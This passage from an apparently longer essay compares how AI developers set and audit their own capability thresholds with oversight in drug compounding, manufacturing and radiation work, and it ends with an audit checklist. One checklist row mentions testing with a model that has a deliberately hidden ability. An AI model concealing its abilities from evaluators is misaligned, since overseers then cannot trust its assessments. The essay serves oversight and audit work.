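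Small increases in the alert level add up. If staff raised it by 40% after each unwelcome result, five increases would take it from 10 hours to 54. A model just below 54 hours could then have a successor at about 150 hours by the next assessment, even without a jump in capability.

Anthropic's February 2026 policy revision is harder to classify. The earlier version attached required safeguards to each capability threshold. The new one relies more on written risk reports and on public goals that the company will grade itself on but does not treat as firm commitments. Anthropic says the thresholds proved more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. A laboratory trial it supported was slow and did not settle the question.

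Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but it mostly did not. The company says some later safeguards might be impossible for one company to build, and cites RAND's judgement that its highest security level, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is not yet achievable. Anthropic could have defined its future requirements loosely enough to meet them easily, but thought that would defeat their purpose. GovAI points out that the old rules also gave a company a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so might force it to pause.

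GovAI's researchers still have several objections. Without the commitment to pause, they think Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they expect that admitting such risks in a report would attract less attention than breaking a promise. Other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules. Anthropic also sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. The researchers suggest that it could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability level.

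But after further study, they took a more positive view. Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards, and they would rather the company be honest about its constraints than make promises it would not keep. The old commitment was also weaker than it looked. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let it do so if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, which is a much more ordinary situation.

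Anthropic published its reasons and acted before it reached the highest levels, which counts in its favour. But only one of those reasons, the ambiguity of the tests, concerns measurement. The others concern cost, politics and competitors, and would still apply if the danger were greater than the company had thought. The revision also removed the lower of two thresholds for AI research, which a model would reach if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic had promised to explain in writing, at that point, how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The ambiguity of the test results was a reason to keep this lower threshold.

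### Who sets the limits and who inspects them

A government ministry, not TEPCO, raised the dose limit for TEPCO's workers, and the ministry had to consider the workers and the plant's neighbours as well as the company. Anthropic and Google DeepMind, by contrast, decide on changes to their own thresholds.

| Practice | Who sets the higher level | Who sets the lower level | Who checks from outside |
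|---|---|---|---|
| Control charts | The factory | The factory | Customers, by inspecting the product |
| Sterile drugs | The plant, up to the regulator's maximum | The plant | Government inspectors |
| Radiation work | The law | Usually the employer | The regulator, which can inspect records |
| AI capabilities | The developer | The developer, if there is one | Outside reviewers, in limited cases |

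A factory can set its own control limits without much danger to others, because it bears most of the cost of a bad batch. A dangerous AI model would mostly harm people outside the company that developed it. Yet developers still write their own thresholds, even where the law requires them to publish the frameworks that contain them.

Outside checks on AI developers are growing but remain narrow. According to GovAI, a third party checks each year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures. The outside review of risk reports, described earlier, depends on whether Anthropic considers the model highly capable and the public version significantly redacted. Google DeepMind aims to inform governments if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. Anthropic and Google DeepMind each decide whether their own conditions for these last two measures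 are met.

The NECC case is a reason not to expect too much from inspectors. The FDA had inspected the company in three separate periods since 2002, and the state pharmacy board had investigated at least twelve complaints. In a 2006 warning letter, the FDA threatened to seize NECC's products or seek a court order. Its commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, conceded at a U.S. House hearing that the agency did not inspect the company again until the outbreak.

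Hamburg argued that the letter was mainly about a different problem, the copying of a commercial drug, and that a follow-up visit would not have prevented the outbreak. That may be true of a visit in 2007. But an inspector in the summer of 2012 could have compared the plate results with the investigation files and found that there were no investigations.

The FDA's powers were also in doubt because states were the main regulators of compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs for individual patients. NECC claimed to be one while it shipped large batches around the country, and Robinson testified to seeing orders for patients with names such as "Mickey Mouse". An AI developer also has some influence over which rules apply to a model. Google DeepMind may skip the full capability assessment for a small release to trusted testers if an internal body considers the remaining risk acceptable. That exception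 is sensible, but someone outside the company should check how often the company uses it and for which models.

The state board relied on an outside evaluator, which reported in 2006 that NECC was complying with its agreement. The board's staff had learned that the head of the evaluating organization had been convicted of crimes that left 18 people blind, but they did not tell board members before the board accepted the report. Anyone who relies on an independent review has to check both the review and the reviewer.

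### An audit list

An auditor should start from raw records instead of summaries prepared for the visit. When inspectors reached NECC in September 2012, they found signs of bleach and employees cleaning the sterile areas, and prosecutors later established that staff had falsified cleaning logs. Massachusetts began unannounced inspections of similar pharmacies that November. At an AI developer, the computing system's logs record which models staff trained and tested, and they are harder to alter afterwards than a report.

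If there are few excursions, the auditor should check them all. If there are hundreds, a large enough random sample will do. If 20 randomly chosen excursions all have a proper investigation file, as many as 14% of all excursions could still lack one. As with cleanroom plates, it takes a random sample of 59, all with proper files, to be 95% confident that the share is below 5%.

A drill is also worthwhile. With a senior manager's agreement, the auditor can insert an artificially high score into the results and time how long it takes someone to restrict the model.

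The questions below are for an AI developer, but most would need little change for a drug plant or an employer of radiation workers.

| Question | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| 1. Which models did staff not assess, and why? | Training records from the computing system, compared with the list of assessments |
| 2. How did staff calculate each level? | The growth rate, assessment interval and allowance for jumps, so that the auditor can repeat the calculation |
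| 3. Can the test detect the dangerous ability? | Error bars, scores at increasing token budgets, and results from a model with a deliberately hidden ability |
| 4. What happened after each excursion? | Original test results, matched by date with investigation files and corrections |
| 5. Can staff trace everything a result affects? | For several past excursions, a list of every version and product built from the model |
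| 6. Who receives a high result, and can that person stop work? | A name and a deputy, their training, their written authority and an occasion when one of them used it |
| 7. How many alerts are waiting, and for how long? | Weekly counts, the time to first response and the share of alerts that proved real |
| 8. What do staff do with a result they do not believe? | The written rule, every dismissed result with proof of the error, and the outcome of the last drill |
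| 9. Which levels have changed, and what prompted each change? | Old and new values, the results known at the time, the name of the approver and any end date |
| 10. Who has checked the system from outside, and did they come back? | The reviewer's background and payments from the company, the unredacted records they saw, and proof that the company corrected earlier faults |
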